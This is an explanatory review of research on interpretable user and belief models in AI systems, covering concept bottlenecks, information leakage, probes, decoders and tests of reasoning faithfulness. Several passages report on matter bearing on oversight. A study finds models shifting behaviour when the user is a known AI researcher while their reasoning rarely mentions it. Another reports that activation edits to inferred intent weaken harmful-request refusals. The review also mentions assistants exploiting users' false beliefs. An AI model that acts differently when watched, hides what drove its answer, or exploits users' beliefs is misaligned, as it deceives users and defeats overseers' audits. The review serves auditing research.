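| Does the reading hold elsewhere? | Only where the rules apply | Depends on the model's estimates | Each new kind of case needs a new test |

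### Modules that a policy can bypass

The belief record does well on the third question because people wrote all of its code. In a learned module, designers choose the variables, but training determines how the rest of the network uses them. The network may not use the module at all, or it may hold a second estimate of the same variables in activations that nobody labelled.

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) studied agents that had to predict named concepts before acting. In a game of tag, two defenders kept two attackers away from a goal. The concepts included which attacker to pursue and whether the attackers were coming from the left, coming from the right or moving at random. In the strict version, the agents chose their actions from the predicted concepts alone, an arrangement called a concept bottleneck.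 The other version added a side channel of 23 unlabelled numbers.

The researchers trained both versions in simulation and then ran them on real robots, where the networks predicted many of the concepts incorrectly. They measured how often the defenders won, with and without someone supplying the correct values.

| Version | Wins without corrections | Wins with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Strict bottleneck | 25% | 95% |
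| With side channel | 10% | 0% |

Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the drop from two wins to none means little, but the corrections clearly helped the strict version and not the other. The side channel may not fully explain the difference. The version that had it also lacked concepts for the attackers' positions and orientations, so the researchers could not correct those. When they corrected only the three concepts that both versions shared, the strict version won just 20% of its games. Anything the other version learned about positions had to pass through the side channel, where the researchers could not correct it.

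Partial corrections may also do harm. The strict version won 80% of games when the researchers corrected only positions and orientations, but 60% when they corrected everything except the attackers' strategy.

These agents' concepts affected their behavior. In simulation, forcing the strategy variable to "left" or "right" moved the defenders to that side. But reward alone does not guarantee this dependence. A third network, which had no concepts, won 35% of its games on the real robots by driving in circles and tagging constantly, whatever the attackers did.

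Zabounidis and colleagues tried to keep concept information out of the side channel by training its activations to be uncorrelated with the concepts. This is a weak guarantee, since two variables can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other. They also could often only partly decorrelate the two, because going further made training unstable.

### Extra information in the labelled values

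Even a strict bottleneck can carry more than its labels describe. Suppose a module outputs the probability that a user knows about a change, and training has led it to output 0.91 for managers and 0.93 for everyone else. An auditor reads both as "knows", but the later layers can treat the two groups differently. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces this problem, called leakage, to the use of such graded values. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

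leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the correct output, c is the value rounded to yes or no, ĉ is the exact value, and H is the uncertainty that remains about y, in bits. If half of the users marked "knows" need a reminder and the second decimal place reveals which half, the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Rounding every value removes this leakage, but a belief module would then treat a user who probably knows the same as one who certainly does.

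An ordinary accuracy test can miss leakage because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes, leakage does not directly affect performance. The paper tests for leakage by trying to predict the answer from the concepts least related to it. If the network's values for those concepts predict the answer better than the true values do, the network's values must contain information beyond the concepts themselves.

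*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead retrains the network after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so the labels no longer describe the images. A network that relies on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for ten image classes and 1% for a hundred. One earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked a lot of information past its concepts. Developers could adapt this test to a belief module by shuffling the labels for what each user knows. If the retrained assistant still informed the right users, it would be getting information about what they know by another route.

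A module that passes such tests is useful for finding faults. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes agents that act only on their own concept estimates. If two of them collide, comparing their estimates may show which one was wrong about its teammate's location.

### Reading a chatbot's model of its user

Researchers have also tried to read and edit what a chatbot infers about the person it is talking to. Most of this work concerns traits such as age and gender, which aren't mental states, but an auditor would need the same tools to find out what beliefs a chatbot attributes to Ruth.

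In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write conversations with users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status. After the last message they added a phrase such as "I think the gender of this user is" and trained linear probes on LLaMa2Chat-13B's activations at that point. The best probes identified the user's attribute correctly in 94–98% of new conversations.

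A second set of probes, trained without the added phrase, was slightly less accurate (91–96%) but better for steering. The researchers steered the chatbot towards contrasting traits and asked GPT-4 to match each answer to its trait. GPT-4 matched them correctly on 93–100% of questions with the second set and 80–93% with the first. The activations that are best for reading a trait are therefore not always the best ones to edit.

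Nineteen people then used a dashboard that showed the chatbot's estimates of them. After six turns, the estimates matched the users' own descriptions 78% of the time. Over the whole conversation, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). An auditor, though, needs the dashboard to show what the chatbot believes about the user, even when that belief is false. The dashboard listed one man as female, and the chatbot suggested dresses to him, so the dashboard had correctly shown the chatbot's mistaken belief. The controls also revealed unexpected effects. When the researchers set socioeconomic status to "low", the chatbot said there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before.

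The probes' high scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user, because the role-played users had been written to reveal their traits. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier only on short sequences from the text of the same conversations. It scored 92–98%, and the score of every published reading probe fell within its margin of error. Chen and colleagues' steering results avoid this objection because they show that the edited directions affect the answers.

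Garg proposes comparing each probe with a floor, the score that the text alone allows, and a ceiling, the best possible score:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With a floor of 95% and a ceiling of 100%, a probe that scores 96% has added only a fifth of what it could. Other probes do much better by this measure. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers to detect true statements were 97% accurate on translations from Spanish, while a text classifier trained the same way scored 49%. A probe for what Ruth knows would need a similar test, on conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the answer.

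#### Decoders and editable summaries

Later work goes beyond training a separate probe for each trait. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract a chatbot's representation of its user from its activations. One of their concerns is that an assistant might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce unfounded fears. Their decoder did better than asking the model directly, and it predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits.

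Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a related method from 2026. One language model puts an activation into words, and another reconstructs the activation from those words. The descriptions can reveal traits such as a user's gender. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so a plausible description could be wrong and still needs a causal test.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a summary that researchers can both read and edit. They gave a model real conversations and asked it multiple-choice questions about the user, for example whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They then trained two matrices, A and B, while leaving the model itself unchanged:

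v = A · h
h′ = h* + B · v

A compresses h, the model's activation at the end of the conversation, into a list of 128 numbers, v. B adds v to h*, the activation in a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation. Training adjusts A and B until the copy gives the same answers as the original, so v has to encode what the model would say about the user.

In Llama-3.1-8B, editing v changed 78% of the targeted answers, while edits of the same size to the full activation changed 21%. Editing v also changed 37% of the answers about the 12 untargeted traits, so correcting one mistaken inference this way could introduce several others.

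Intent is closer to a mental state than gender is, and editing it had a larger effect. Changing the model's activations to shift the inferred intent from adversarial towards benign lowered its refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%. An equivalent edit to gender had about as little effect as a random one. The inferred intent therefore influences what the model does, but it isn't the only influence, since the model still refused most of the requests. Anyone with access to the activations could also use such an edit to weaken the model's safeguards.

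Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes still work in new situations. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly implied a trait scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.7 on both. An auditor who trained a probe on sentences like "Ruth has not heard about the change" could expect a similar drop when users only hint at what they know.

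*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) studies how hints about a user's identity affect a model's responses. When a user mentions Kwanzaa or writes "no cap", the model may change its recommendations to fit a demographic stereotype. The hint also shifts the model's activations, and in certain layers, larger shifts go with larger changes in the recommendations. Researchers can use the direction of the shift to suppress the effect.

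Outsiders can't use any of these methods without access to an agent's activations. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) instead uses the agent's answers and actions as evidence. It also notes that an agent may assemble different information about the same user for each request. A correct inference about what the agent used to answer one question may therefore not apply to the next.

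### Where probes and patching stop

Experiments on beliefs have used narrower material than experiments on traits. Steele and colleagues, for example, relied on three sentence templates and did not test whether a model uses a character's belief to predict an action. An auditor who wants to know why an assistant failed to mention a new meeting time would have to build such a test almost from scratch.

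Even if an auditor finds the responsible component, switching it off may not be an option. Sahin and colleagues found that the attention heads that signal an outdated belief also respond to outdated photographs and copied lists in Python. Disabling them to stop an assistant from exploiting its users' false beliefs would probably also damage its ability to follow code. The parameter-damage study described earlier found side effects of this kind.

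### Whether stated reasoning drives the answer

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor could read what the assistant wrote about Ruth. This works only if the written reasoning includes whatever determined the reply.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models 280 user identities in tasks where the user's identity should not have mattered. When the user was identified as a well-known person in AI, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would follow through on its own decisions. The drop was 5 points for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training. The models' reasoning mentioned who the user was in only 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%), but the researchers could see only summaries of this reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

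In a comparison of 24 models, older ones mentioned the user's identity more often: GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The latest GPT and Claude models mentioned it in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. These experiments concern who the user is, not what the user believes, but they show that an inference about a person can affect an answer without appearing in the reasoning. An inference about what Ruth knows might do the same.

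Chung and colleagues tested stated beliefs more directly. They gave Jev, the model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, 400 questions about what a character would do next. In some versions they added a related question about what the character believed or was aware of, followed by either Jev's own answer or the opposite one. The table shows how often Jev then predicted the action correctly.

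| Added to the prompt | BigToM | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| Question about the character's mental state | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| Question and Jev's own answer | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| Question and the opposite answer | 97.0% | 75.5% |

If Jev had based its predictions on the stated belief, reversing the belief should have reversed most of them. The reversal made almost no difference on BigToM, but it lowered accuracy on SimpleToM by 13 points, so the stated belief had some influence there. Jev made exactly the same predictions when the answer to the added question was always "No" as when it used its own answers, so the gain did not depend on working out what each character knew. Jev doesn't write out its reasoning, and models that do may depend more on what they have written.

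An auditor can run a similar test on the assistant. If its reasoning contains "Ruth already knows about the new time", the auditor changes this to "Ruth doesn't know about the new time" and lets the model continue from there. If the reply still leaves out the new time, the original sentence did not determine the omission.

Reading the activations instead does not remove the problem. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) finds that language models represent a speaker's intent more reliably than they act on it. A probe could correctly detect that the assistant had registered Ruth's ignorance even if its reply ignored it.

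### Easier correction or wider coverage

The strongest argument for explicit variables is that they make errors easier to fix. Someone with no training in machine learning can find Ruth's entry, see the reason for it and correct it. A developer can then fix the rule for every user and confirm that the mistake is gone. With a plain language model, the equivalent repair might take a research project, and might change the model's behaviour towards users who had no problem.

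Emergent models do better in cases that no designer anticipated. If Ruth writes "Sorry, I've been offline since Monday", a language model may well infer that she missed the announcement. A belief record needs a rule for that sentence, and more rules for a forwarded screenshot or a puzzled reply.

The game of tag gives a rough measure of this trade-off. In simulation, the strict version won 83% of games with its full list of concepts, but only 23% without positions and orientations. With the same short list and a side channel, agents won 51%, although the results varied widely between training runs. The side channel partly made up for the missing concepts, but no one could correct the information that passed through it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) also notes that closing such a channel can substantially reduce accuracy.

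The better choice depends on whether designers can list what matters and on how much harm a mistake would do. A hospital that needs to know which nurses have heard about a patient's allergy can list the ways they might hear, and can have the system notify anyone whose status is uncertain. An assistant for everyday conversation can't rely on such a list. It could use a language model to fill in a small record of what the user knows, then apply a fixed rule to that record alone to decide whether to mention a change. The model could still fill in the record wrongly, but a person could find and correct the error. The entries would need to be fixed values such as "knows", "doesn't know" and "unclear", because free text would let other information reach the rule.
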